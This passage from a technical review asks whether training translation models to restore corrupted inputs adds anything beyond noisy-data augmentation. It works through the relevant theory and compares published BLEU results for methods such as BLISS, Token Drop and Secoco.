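| Adversarial invariance, Cheng and colleagues (2018) | No words; noisy encodings come to resemble clean ones | The encoder, against a discriminator | Passes over clean and perturbed copies, and a discriminator | Nothing |

Most of these methods don't slow down the final model, so in practice they differ mainly in how much computation they add to training. BLISS and TAFT require the least extra computation when added to an existing system. A second decoder requires the most, since it slows down every translation as well as training.

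The loss weights are not comparable across designs because they scale different quantities. BLISS multiplies a sum over tokens by 0.005, Baziotis and colleagues multiply an average of binary losses by 25, and controlled denoising multiplies a squared distance between vectors by 0.25. The weight alone does not show how strongly restoration affects the encoder, and a weight that works for one loss may not work for another.

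The designs need different controls. In BLISS, TAFT, dual-channel decoding, controlled denoising and adversarial invariance, the main loss already uses corrupted sentences, so removing the extra loss term leaves only data augmentation. Passban and colleagues ran this control by fine-tuning the same model on the same misspellings with the usual targets. For Zhao and colleagues' dialogue model, a fair control would have to add corrupted conversations to the main loss. Zhou and colleagues' system also needs a control for model size, because removing the denoising decoder removes a large part of the network.

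## Theoretical reasons why restoring the input might help, and their limits

There are good theoretical reasons to train on corrupted inputs, but several apply equally to augmentation alone. The classic results on input noise and word replacement don't include a loss for restoring the input, and the theory of denoising autoencoders doesn't cover models that also learn a separate task such as translation. Only a few results cover training on a main loss and an auxiliary loss together, and they concern networks much simpler than a Transformer.

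### Input noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Adding a little random noise to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising the network for reacting strongly to them, as Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take a network with one output $f(x)$, a target $t$ and the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-t)^2$. Each input component $x_i$ receives noise $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$, uncorrelated with the noise on the other components. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

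$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\sum_i\xi_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}$$

The next step is to put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ average to zero, while $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $\eta^2$ if $i=j$ and to zero otherwise. To second order, the average loss is

$$\frac12(f-t)^2+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(f-t)\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

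The second-derivative term vanishes at the minimum. With enough data and a flexible network, $f(x)$ there differs from the average target by an amount of order $\eta^2$, so the whole term is only of order $\eta^4$. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in this term, which makes no difference to the result.) The remaining penalty is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

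With one input and a noise variance of 0.04, a function with slope 3 pays a penalty of 0.18 and one with slope 1 pays 0.02. Training therefore favours the flatter function unless the data justify the steeper one. The result is exact in linear regression because the second derivatives are zero. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that input noise in this case is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights.

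This argument supports augmentation, since the loss contains only the ordinary target. It also fits text poorly, because replacing "birds" with "lamps" moves the embedding a long way, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the function's value at a distant one. The Gaussian noise that Cheng and colleagues added to word embeddings in 2018 comes closer to Bishop's assumptions. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) draws the same contrast with its own method, which sets a share of the input values to zero. The aim was for the network to fill in missing information, which takes more than a smooth function.

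### Replacing words as smoothing

*Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) makes a different argument for discrete words. Older language models predicted the next word by counting short word sequences. A sequence that never occurred in the training text got probability zero, so developers smoothed the estimates by mixing in less specific ones, such as the overall frequency of the next word.

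Word replacement does this automatically. Suppose a model predicts word $b$ from the preceding word $a$, and a program replaces the preceding word with probability $\gamma$, choosing each new word as often as it occurs in the corpus. If $c(a,b)$ counts how often $b$ follows $a$, the expected count after replacement is

$$(1-\gamma)\,c(a,b)+\gamma\,p(a)\,c(b)$$

The first term counts the pairs that survive, and the second counts the cases where a random $a$ lands in front of $b$. The expected count of $a$ itself stays at $c(a)$, because the replacements follow the word frequencies. Dividing by $c(a)$ gives

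$$p_\gamma(b\mid a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(b\mid a)+\gamma\,p(b)$$

If "birds" never follows "nine" in the corpus but makes up 0.1% of all words, a replacement rate of 0.2 raises its probability after "nine" from zero to 0.0002. The same rate makes the estimate for "Dumpty" after "Humpty" no better, lowering it from nearly 1 to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues therefore replaced a word more often if many different words follow it. They also chose replacements that occur in varied contexts, so they rarely inserted "Francisco", which is frequent but nearly always follows "San".

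The smoothing derivation concerns the words before the predicted word, which in an encoder-decoder model are the decoder's earlier output words. Xie and colleagues write that it is unclear whether noise in the source sentence should help. In their English-German test, noise in the source alone raised BLEU from 24.6 to 24.8, and noise in the target alone raised it to 25.6. Smoothing thus gives little support to corrupting the source, which is what BLISS and most of the other designs do. Even for language models, according to *Induced Model Matching* (2024), noise in the context alone amounts to smoothing only in special cases, such as a constant replacement rate with frequency-based replacements. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) offers another justification, in which word replacement approximates a Bayesian model and yields a penalty on squared weights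 that depends on the data.

### Moving corrupted inputs back towards the data

Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most random arrangements of pixels don't look like a photograph, and most random word sequences aren't sentences. Vincent and colleagues pictured the data as lying near a curved, low-dimensional surface called a manifold. Corruption usually moves a point off this surface, and a denoising autoencoder learns to move it back.

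Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out the direction and size of this move. For a squared-error loss and Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible reconstruction $r^*(x)$ differs from the input by about

$$r^*(x)-x\;\approx\;\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the clean data. The derivative points towards inputs that are more probable, so the autoencoder moves each point uphill in probability. If the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the derivative is $-x$. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, the formula moves a point at 2.0 to 1.8, close to the exact optimum of 1.82.

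Alain and Bengio also showed that the denoising loss with small noise is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert r(x)-x\rVert^2+\sigma^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The second term is Bishop's sensitivity penalty again, now applied to the reconstruction. The first term limits how far the penalty can reduce sensitivity, because a constant function would give every input the same reconstruction. The best compromise is a function that responds strongly to differences along the surface, which distinguish one real input from another, and weakly to departures from the surface.

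The formula assumes continuous inputs, noise approaching zero, unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. It doesn't apply directly to text, because words are discrete and we can't take derivatives with respect to them. The more general idea still applies. Given a corrupted sentence, an ideal token classifier trained with cross-entropy outputs the probability of each possible original token. But this only concerns the input. Whether knowing the probable original tokens improves a translation depends on what the model has already learned from the translation loss.

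### What an ideal model would learn

The connection between restoring and translating follows from the rules of probability. For a clean input $x$, a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ and an output $y$,

$$p(y\mid\tilde{x})=\sum_x p(y\mid x,\tilde{x})\,p(x\mid\tilde{x})=\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\tilde{x})$$

The second equality assumes that, once $x$ is known, the corruption provides no further information about $y$. This holds when a program corrupts the source without using the translation, but it can fail for natural noise. For example, misspellings are more common in casual writing, so they may be evidence for a casual translation even when the intended words are obvious.

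Take the running example again, but suppose the corrupted sentence reads "the old man feeds two docks". Only two originals are plausible, "birds" with probability 0.8 and "ducks" with probability 0.2. A translator uses "Vögel" (birds) with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, since "ducks" would normally be "Enten". Then

$$p(\text{Vögel}\mid\tilde{x})=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$$

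A system that first picks the most likely original sentence and then translates it would give "Vögel" a probability of 0.9, which is too high. Its average cross-entropy on this word (counting every other word as one alternative) is 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the correct probability. It is better to keep information about both possible originals until translation, which is possible with an encoder's vectors but not with a single repaired sentence.

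The ideal restoring model learns $p(x\mid\tilde{x})$, one of the two factors in the sum. Separate token classifiers learn only the probabilities for each token individually, but translation requires the joint probabilities. If two damaged words were originally either "San Francisco" or "New York", with equal odds, each classifier can correctly give its two candidates a probability of 0.5, but these predictions fit "San York" equally well.

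With augmentation alone, a model can learn the whole sum without learning either factor separately. Cross-entropy on pairs of $\tilde{x}$ and $y$ is lowest when the model outputs $p(y\mid\tilde{x})$, which a large enough network would learn from unlimited data. A restoring loss gives this ideal model no extra information about the output, because the user supplies only $\tilde{x}$ and not the original sentence. If the loss improves a real model, the reason must be limited data, easier optimisation, or a better place in the network for the correction.

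### Gains from limited data

The most obvious reason is limited data. A developer may have only one translation of each sentence but can generate any number of corrupted copies, each with a known correct restoration. The model might therefore learn to restore corrupted text more quickly than it learns to translate it.

A result by Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, shows how a reconstruction loss can limit overfitting. They studied a linear network in which one matrix $F$ compresses the input, and two further matrices predict the target and reconstruct the input from the result:

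$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L_p(W_pFx_i,\,y_i)+L_r(W_rFx_i,\,x_i)\Big]$$

Their proof uses uniform stability. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one of its $n$ training examples changes the loss on any test point by at most a small amount. Le and colleagues proved that this amount shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and an earlier theorem uses stability to bound the gap between training and test error. Without reconstruction, many different matrices $F$ might predict the training targets equally well, and one new example could make the algorithm switch from one to another. Reconstruction narrows the choice because $F$ must also help reconstruct the inputs. Penalising the squared weights gives the same $1/n$ rate, but shrinks every weight whether or not it is useful.

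The most important of the proof's assumptions is that when two versions of $F$ lead to similar reconstructions, they also lead to similar predictions. Another is that a small set of training inputs is enough to rebuild nearly any other input. The theorem covers reconstruction of clean inputs, not denoising, and assumes that the test data come from the training distribution. A smaller gap between training and test error doesn't guarantee a lower test error, because reconstruction can raise the training error. In the paper's curves for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, reconstruction lowered the accuracy of small networks with ReLU units, although the abstract says that it "never harms performance". Reconstruction helped only once the hidden layer was more than about half as large as the input, and the gain eventually reached about two percentage points.

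Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, gave conditions under which predicting one part of the input from another reduces the number of labels needed. Call the visible part $x_1$, the hidden part $x_2$ and the label $y$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent given the label, the best prediction of $x_2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2\mid x_1]=\sum_y p(y\mid x_1)\,\mathbb{E}[x_2\mid y]$$

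The model has to use the label probabilities to predict the hidden part, even though it was trained without labels. Suppose the label is "cooking" or "sport", and the hidden word is "oven" 2% of the time in cooking texts and 0.1% of the time in sport texts. If the model predicts "oven" with probability 1.05%, the text has an even chance of being about cooking. A linear formula recovers the label probability from the prediction, so a small labelled set is enough to fit the formula. With $k$ labels, $n$ labelled examples and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error exceeds the best possible by about $\sigma^2k/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

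Exact independence is rare. In the approximate case, the bound becomes roughly

$$\sigma^2\frac{d_2}{n}+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{b^2}$$

where $d_2$ is the number of components in $x_2$, $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures the departure from independence, $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the error in predicting $x_2$, and $b$ reflects how closely $x_2$ depends on the label. Only the first term falls as labelled data increase. Lee and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the representation may be necessary to remove the rest.

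Translation differs greatly from this setting. The simpler theorem requires the number of possible labels to be smaller than the number of components in $x_2$. If $x_2$ represents one hidden word from a vocabulary of 32,768, the theorem allows fewer than 32,768 possible outputs, while the number of possible German sentences is practically unlimited. The training procedure also differs. Lee and colleagues first learn from plentiful unlabelled data and then fit a linear layer, which resembles denoising pre-training more than an auxiliary loss on the task's own inputs.

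A denoising model trained on a few clean inputs may restore new ones badly, even though a developer can generate endless corruptions of each input. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) analyses linear denoising autoencoders whose inputs have more components than there are training examples. Test error peaks when the two numbers are nearly equal. A wider middle layer loses less of the signal but fits more of the random noise in the training set. Adding a skip connection, which passes the input straight to the output, reduces this overfitting.

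### Gains from the training process

An auxiliary loss can also help when data are unlimited and the best solution stays the same. In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026), Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella studied a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the main task and one for the auxiliary task. Another network of the same form generates the correct answers, with random noise added. The training uses a new example at every step, so it can't overfit a fixed data set. For a linear network with a small learning rate, the main task's error settles at

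$$E=E_0\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

where $E_0$ is the error without the auxiliary task, $\lambda$ is the auxiliary weight (the main weight is 1), and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best value of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation. The formula gives these changes in error:

| Auxiliary weight $\lambda$ | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
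|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| 0.41 | −17% | −4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +67% | +17% |

The auxiliary loss has two competing effects. The auxiliary answers provide a second noisy measurement of the shared hidden layer, and averaging the two measurements reduces the noise. But the extra loss makes each training step larger, which increases random fluctuations around the solution. The auxiliary loss has no effect when the tasks are uncorrelated, and it does harm when its weight is above 1. Simulations with nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern, usually with a best weight of 0.41 or less.

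The same gain may be easy to get without an auxiliary task. In the linear model, $E_0$ is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate by 17% would reduce the final error as much as the best auxiliary task can. The auxiliary task's advantage disappears if the learning rate falls towards zero during training, as it often does in practice. Milanesio and colleagues also found that, from some random starting points, the main task failed to converge alone but converged with an auxiliary task. This finding may be more relevant to large networks, but their analysis of it is preliminary.

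BLISS uses weights of 0.005, but the table doesn't predict its gain, because BLISS's losses have different scales and its inputs are corrupted. The idea that an auxiliary task should get more weight when its targets are less noisy applies more closely to BLISS, because the original word in a corrupted sentence is known exactly, whereas a sentence usually has several good translations and the training pair contains only one.

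The least developed explanation concerns where the model corrects the input. With the translation loss alone, either the encoder or the decoder can correct the corruption, while a loss on the encoder's output favours correction in the encoder. This could make decoding easier, but it could also use encoder capacity that translation needs. None of these theorems treats the encoder and decoder separately, so they can't establish which effect is larger.

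### Ignoring damage or keeping track of it

There is also a theoretical reason to expect harm, because position prediction requires the encoder to preserve differences in word order that augmentation encourages it to ignore. Augmentation pairs "the old man feeds two birds" and its shuffled version "the man old feeds two birds" with the same German sentence. The easiest way to produce the same output is to encode both sentences alike, and Vincent and colleagues explicitly wanted damaged inputs to produce nearly the same representation as clean ones. For position prediction, however, the vector at place 2 must indicate position 2 when the sentence is clean and position 3 when "man" has moved there. An encoder that completely ignored word order would handle the shuffle well but fail at position prediction.

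The two aims are compatible in principle, because vectors that encode only original positions can be the same for both sentences. But the encoder has to detect the move and compute an exact position, even where the order makes no difference to the translation. Sometimes the corrupted sentence doesn't determine the original position. "Big old house" and "old big house" are both possible, though not equally natural, so the classifier has to estimate which one the writer used.

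Token recovery is more compatible with teaching the encoder to ignore damage, since "birds" is the right answer for both the clean and the corrupted sentence. But it can also require detail that the translation doesn't need. An encoder trained only to translate could represent "big" and "large" identically, since both can become "groß", but recovering the original token requires keeping them distinct.

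Whether such differences slow down the main task depends on the gradients. If $g_m$ and $g_a$ are the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses, a small training step of size $\mu$ changes the main loss by about

$$-\mu\left(\lVert g_m\rVert^2+\lambda\,g_m\cdot g_a\right)$$

A negative product $g_m\cdot g_a$ means the losses pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions. If $\lVert g_m\rVert^2$ is 1 and the product is −2, an auxiliary weight of 0.1 removes a fifth of the progress on the main task, and a weight of 0.5 removes all of it. A weight of 0.005 removes only 1%, but at that weight a helpful auxiliary gradient, with a product of +2, would also add only 1%.

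### Noise unlike the training noise

None of these arguments shows that restoration protects a model against errors of a new kind. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty clear. If $q(\tilde{x}\mid x)$ is the probability that the corruption turns $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, then

$$p(x\mid\tilde{x})=\frac{q(\tilde{x}\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}q(\tilde{x}\mid x')\,p(x')}$$

The right restoration depends on the kind of noise as well as on the language. In the example with "docks", the probabilities of 0.8 for "birds" and 0.2 for "ducks" are right if a program picks replacements at random, because it is equally likely to replace either word with "docks". A person who types "docks" probably meant "ducks". If this error is 20 times as likely from "ducks" as from "birds", the probabilities become 0.17 for "birds" and 0.83 for "ducks", and the probability of "Vögel" falls from 0.74 to 0.23. A model trained perfectly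 on random replacements would still give "Vögel" a probability of 0.74. A restoring loss with the same corruption would teach it the same wrong probabilities for "birds" and "ducks".

The other factor, $p(x)$, describes which sentences are likely and doesn't depend on the noise. If a model learns more about the language from restoring inputs than from translating, some of that knowledge could help with new errors. This is a reasonable hope, but the theorems don't show how large the benefit would be.

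A few results allow the training and test noise to differ in limited ways. Bishop's derivation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so a network trained with small Gaussian noise is equally protected, to second order, against other small noise with the same variance. Ham and colleagues allow the test noise to be stronger or weaker than the training noise, provided that both are Gaussian and the clean test data lie in the same low-dimensional space as the training data. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best sequence of noise levels for training a denoising autoencoder. The best schedule usually lowered the noise at first and raised it moderately near the end. It reduced error by about 10–30% more than training at the test noise level throughout, so matching the test noise is not always best. However, the calculation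 requires knowing the test level in advance and again assumes Gaussian noise.

Domain shift changes $p(x)$, but the bounds for supervised autoencoders and for predicting hidden parts of the input both assume that test data come from the training distribution. A model that has learned to treat "docks" as a probable error for "birds" may also do so in a sentence about a railway that feeds two docks, where "docks" is correct.

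## Experiments that compare the losses with augmentation alone

We can't tell from theory how much a restoring loss adds to augmentation alone, and only a few experiments come close to isolating its effect. In most of their comparisons, the loss adds less than one BLEU point, and corruption alone often accounts for most of the gain. The loss adds the most, about 2 to 3 points, on two noisy test sets, one of Chinese dialogue and one of French social media posts.

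### Token Drop: hiding words and naming them

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2020) made the cleanest comparison on ordinary text in *Token Drop mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained Transformer-base models on 1.25 million Chinese-English and 610,000 English-Romanian sentence pairs. They replaced 15% of the source tokens with the unknown-word token and hid 20% or 30% of the previous target tokens fed to the decoder during training. Two auxiliary losses, each with a weight of 1, trained the encoder to predict the hidden source tokens and to classify each token as hidden or not.

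| Training | Chinese-English | English-Romanian | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 45.47 | 34.60 | 33.96 |
| Hidden tokens, no extra loss | 47.16 | 35.28 | 35.13 |
| With the hidden-or-not loss | 47.39 | 35.49 | 35.38 |
| With the naming loss | 47.75 | 35.75 | 35.38 |
| With both losses | 47.84 | 35.67 | 35.69 |

Hiding tokens raised BLEU by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and the two losses together added another 0.4 to 0.7. The losses account for about a third of the total gain in all three columns (29%, 36% and 32%). This consistency suggests that they help a little, even though each score appears to come from a single run.

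It's less clear that the improvement comes from restoration. The hidden-or-not loss is very easy to minimise, because every hidden token has the same embedding and the encoder can recognise it without context. It still came with a gain of 0.2 to 0.25 points in each column. Either differences of this size arise by chance, or almost any extra loss on the encoder has a slight regularising effect. Part of the naming loss's gain could have the same cause.

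Zhang, Duan and colleagues also tested the full system on damaged input by hiding 15% of the source words in the Chinese-English validation set. The plain model's score fell from 47.44 to 23.20 BLEU, while the full system's fell from 48.75 to 41.64. They didn't test the version of the system without the losses this way, so the results don't show whether the losses contributed to the robustness.

### BLISS and its missing control

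Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested BLISS on a wider range of tasks, again with the smaller Transformer. For translation, they used 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, 610,000 English-Romanian pairs and 4.5 million English-German pairs. They used about 1.3 million pairs for grammar correction and 300,000 news articles with summaries for summarisation. They compared BLISS with five augmentation methods that add no restoring loss, including SeqMix, which blends pairs of training examples. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both a summary and a human reference.

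| Method | German-English | English-Romanian | English-German | Grammar, F0.5 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 35.1 | 34.7 | 26.7 | 51.2 | 36.8 |
| Dropping words | 35.4 | 35.2 | 26.5 | 52.6 | 37.1 |
| Placeholder for words | 35.6 | 35.4 | 27.0 | 51.0 | 36.8 |
| Local shuffling | 34.9 | 34.4 | 26.5 | 47.3 | 36.8 |
| SeqMix | 35.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 | 50.8 | 36.9 |
| SwitchOut | 35.6 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 52.3 | 37.1 |
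| BLISS | 35.7 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 37.3 |

BLISS beat plain training by 0.6 to 0.8 BLEU, 2.0 points of F0.5 and 0.5 points of ROUGE-L. Its lead over the best augmentation method for each task was much smaller, at 0.1, 0 and 0.3 BLEU, 0.6 points of F0.5 and 0.2 points of ROUGE-L. Even this lead may overstate the benefit of the losses, because Zhang, Ding and colleagues chose BLISS's corruption settings separately for each task but used a fixed rate of 0.1 for word dropping and placeholders and a fixed window of three words for shuffling.

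Their ablations remove one component at a time.

| Version | German-English | English-Romanian | English-German | Grammar, F0.5 | Summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLISS | 35.7 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 37.3 |
| No token recovery | 35.6 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 51.3 | 37.0 |
| No position prediction | 35.6 | 35.3 | 26.9 | 52.7 | 37.1 |
| Always the maximum damage | 35.6 | 35.2 | 26.9 | 52.6 | 37.0 |
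| No corruption | 35.5 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 52.3 | 36.8 |

Isolating the effect of the losses requires a control that keeps the corruption but removes both losses, and no row does this. Adding up the separate effects can't reliably replace this control. In English-German, removing token recovery lowers the score by 0.5 points and removing position prediction lowers it by 0.4, but the full method gained only 0.6 over plain training. If the two effects simply added, corruption alone would score 26.4, below plain training. This is possible, since local shuffling alone scored 26.5. The effects may also overlap, or the differences may be mostly random.

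In the last row, the input isn't corrupted, so the two classifiers only have to copy. On the two smaller translation sets, the model still scored 0.4 BLEU higher than with plain training, which is at least half of BLISS's whole gain there. Like the gain from Token Drop's hidden-or-not loss, this one can't come from learning to repair anything. Keeping the identity and position of each word in the encoder's vectors may help the decoder, or a difference of 0.4 points may be within the range of chance.

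Zhang, Ding and colleagues came closest to the missing control when they replaced BLISS's own corruption with SwitchOut's. Adding the restoring losses to SwitchOut raised English-German translation from 26.9 to 27.1 BLEU, grammar correction from 52.3 to 52.9 F0.5, and summarisation from 37.1 to 37.3 ROUGE-L. The comparison isn't exact, because SwitchOut normally corrupts the target sentence as well as the source, and they don't report whether the combined version did so or how many sentences it corrupted. The gains are also small. A lead of 0.2 BLEU is a poor guide to which translations people would prefer, and repeating the training could change F0.5 by more than 0.6.

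Grammar correction is itself a restoring task, since the model receives a sentence with errors and has to produce it without them. A loss that trains the encoder to detect words that don't fit the context therefore trains part of what the task requires. It doesn't teach the corrections themselves, because its target is the learner's original sentence, mistakes included. Token recovery mattered most here. Without it, F0.5 fell from 53.2 to 51.3, almost back to the level of plain training, and the model found 32.0% of the needed edits instead of 36.3%. This is the strongest result for a restoring loss in the BLISS experiments, but it is probably a poor guide to translation or summarisation, where the output doesn't repeat the input.

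Zhang, Ding and colleagues also damaged the test sentences, shuffling or replacing 2% to 16% of the words. In English-German, BLISS lost less quality than plain training or the other augmentation methods as the noise increased. It had an advantage over most of the other methods because its training used the same two kinds of noise as the test. They repeated the test on the two smaller translation sets, removing one loss at a time. This made the model less robust, but the effect was fairly small for replaced words and on the German-English data. They suggest that replaced words are easy enough for the model to handle without help. Here too, they did not report results for a version with corruption and neither loss.

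### Misspelled words in English and German

Passban and colleagues did run the full control. They trained a Transformer with eight encoder layers and four decoder layers on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs, and then fine-tuned it for 50,000 steps on text with human misspellings. One version used the ordinary targets, which is augmentation alone, and three others used the extra losses described earlier. The hardest test was far noisier than the training text, with 30% of all words misspelled, and gave these BLEU scores:

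| Direction and input units | No fine-tuning | Augmentation alone | Controlled denoising | Dual-channel decoding | TAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, words | 5.99 | 17.79 | 16.75 | 17.76 | 17.29 |
| English-German, subwords | 11.89 | 21.84 | 22.63 | 21.47 | 21.16 |
| English-German, characters | 15.01 | 23.36 | 23.37 | 23.12 | 22.14 |
| German-English, words | 12.00 | 25.83 | 25.57 | 26.03 | 26.08 |
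| German-English, subwords | 11.48 | 27.51 | 27.50 | 27.65 | 27.63 |
| German-English, characters | 15.93 | 26.49 | 26.40 | 26.78 | 26.53 |

Augmentation alone accounts for nearly all the improvement. With English subwords, it added 9.95 points. Controlled denoising, which pulls a summary of the noisy sentence towards that of a clean one, added a further 0.79, the best result for any extra loss at this noise level. In the other five settings, controlled denoising scored about the same as augmentation alone or lower, and with English words it scored a full point lower.

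Controlled denoising also scored 0.69 points higher than augmentation alone on clean text in the English subword test (29.49 against 28.80). From clean text to 30% misspellings, its score fell by 6.86 points, while the score for augmentation alone fell by 6.96. The extra loss term therefore seems to have improved translation in general while leaving robustness almost unchanged.

Unlike controlled denoising, dual-channel decoding and TAFT specify words. Both scored below augmentation alone in all three English-German settings, by up to 1.22 points. In the German-English settings they scored above it, but by less than 0.3 points. Differences were similarly small with milder noise. For instance, when 10% of English words were misspelled and the models took whole words as input, dual-channel decoding scored 0.33 points above augmentation alone.

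The differences may be small partly because the misspellings were too familiar. With augmentation alone, the German-English subword model's score fell only from 28.46 on clean text to 27.51 when almost a third of the words were misspelled. The test errors came from the same published lists as the training errors, so the model had probably memorised many of the corrections, leaving little for a second loss to improve.

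### A second decoder on social media text

Zhou and colleagues first compared their French-English system, which has a denoising decoder as well as a translation decoder, with a plain Transformer trained on clean parliamentary text. As a control, they then fine-tuned the plain model for one more pass on the synthetic noisy sentences, so that both models had received the same amount of data, and the result made them doubt their method. The two columns show results on two test sets of real social media posts.

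| Model | Original test set | Shared-task test set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, clean text | 22.0 | 25.7 |
| Plain Transformer, synthetic noise added | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| With denoising decoder | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Plain Transformer, synthetic noise and real posts | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| With denoising decoder, real posts added | 31.7 | 32.8 |

On the original test set, the whole gain came from the noisy data. On the other test set, the model with the denoising decoder scored 3.2 points higher than augmentation alone, one of the largest margins in this literature, though the extra decoder also makes the model bigger. After both models were trained further on real social media posts with translations, the plain Transformer was ahead by 2.4 and 3.2 points.

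Zhou and colleagues concluded that most of their improvement came from the noisy text and the resulting adaptation to the domain, rather than from the denoising task. When they read the outputs, they found that the denoising decoder often failed to repair the sentence properly and that the translation decoder made little use of the denoising decoder. They suspected that the cause was the low quality of the synthetic training triples. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what a denoising decoder could do if trained on good data.

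### Missing words in dialogue

The strongest evidence for a restoring loss comes from Secoco, which trains the encoder to predict deletions and insertions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on 1,931 lines of Chinese television dialogue with typos and dropped pronouns and punctuation, and on 1,389 Chinese sentences from speech recognition. They also tested it on 3,000 English news sentences with artificial insertions, deletions and repetitions. The training sets had 48 million, 9 million and 4.5 million sentence pairs, and all the models used the smaller Transformer size.

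| Training | Dialogue | Speech | Noisy news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 31.8 | 11.1 | 24.5 |
| Synthetic noise, no extra loss | 32.6 | 11.7 | 24.8 |
| Separate repair model before translation | 33.2 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| Second decoder that reconstructs the input | 33.7 | 11.8 | 24.6 |
| Secoco, end-to-end mode | 34.8 | 12.4 | 25.1 |

Edit prediction beat augmentation alone by 2.2, 0.7 and 0.3 BLEU points. The dialogue gain is large enough for people reading the translations to notice. The speech gain is harder to interpret, because a system that scores 12 BLEU translates poorly with or without the extra 0.7 points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues generated the training noise to match the types of error in each test set, so the results apply best to developers who already know what errors to expect. The paper doesn't give the proportion of noisy sentences that each system received, so there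 is some doubt about how closely the control matches Secoco.

The same team had found a similar margin with a simpler loss in *Autocorrect in the Process of Translation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which used the same dialogue test set, the same 48 million pairs and a larger Transformer. They deleted pronouns and punctuation marks with a probability of 30% and replaced 1% of words, mostly with words that sound the same. A classifier on the encoder then labelled each token as correct, as a typo, or as marking the place of a missing pronoun or punctuation mark, without identifying the missing word. The weight of the classifier's loss fell from 1 to 0.2 during training.

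Augmentation alone raised the score from 32.7 to 34.1, and adding the labelling loss raised it to 35.9. The plain model scored 36.8 when people had corrected all the errors in the input. Together, the two methods closed most of the gap between noisy and corrected text, and the loss contributed more than half of the improvement.

The benefit of the labelling loss varied by type of error. The plain model translated 26.1% of the missing pronouns correctly. Augmentation raised this to 45.5%, and adding the loss raised it only to 47.2%. On sentences with missing punctuation, the loss added 1.3 BLEU points to augmentation's 33.0. On sentences with typos it made almost no difference (28.7 against 28.8), perhaps because the classifier found only 31% of the real typos, compared with 64% of the artificial ones in the validation data. The overall gain of 1.8 points is larger than the gain for punctuation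 or typos, so some of it probably came from sentences that contained neither. As with controlled denoising, the loss may have improved translation in general as well as the handling of errors.

The labelling loss also benefited from the dialogue setting, because the model could read several neighbouring lines at once and a missing pronoun can often be recovered only from an earlier line. When Wang and colleagues gave the models one sentence at a time, the loss's advantage over augmentation shrank from 1.8 points to 1.1, and augmentation alone recovered slightly more pronouns (36.8% against 34.8%).

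### Choosing the corruption more carefully

A developer could also try to improve how inputs are corrupted. Takase and Kiyono compared simple random changes with two methods that need more computation. Scheduled sampling feeds the decoder some of its own predictions during training. Adversarial perturbation uses the model's gradients to find the small change to the embeddings that raises the loss most. None of the systems was trained with a loss for restoring the corrupted input.

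In Takase and Kiyono's English-German translation experiments with the larger Transformer, randomly replacing words in both the source and the decoder's input raised the average BLEU score over seven test sets from 26.88 to 27.57. Word dropout, which sets the embeddings of some words to zero, reached 27.52. Scheduled sampling scored 26.99. Adversarial perturbation scored 27.34 and trained at only a third of the speed. After they added 20 million synthetic sentence pairs, word dropout again scored higher than adversarial perturbation, with 29.78 compared with 29.43, and training without perturbation scored 29.02.

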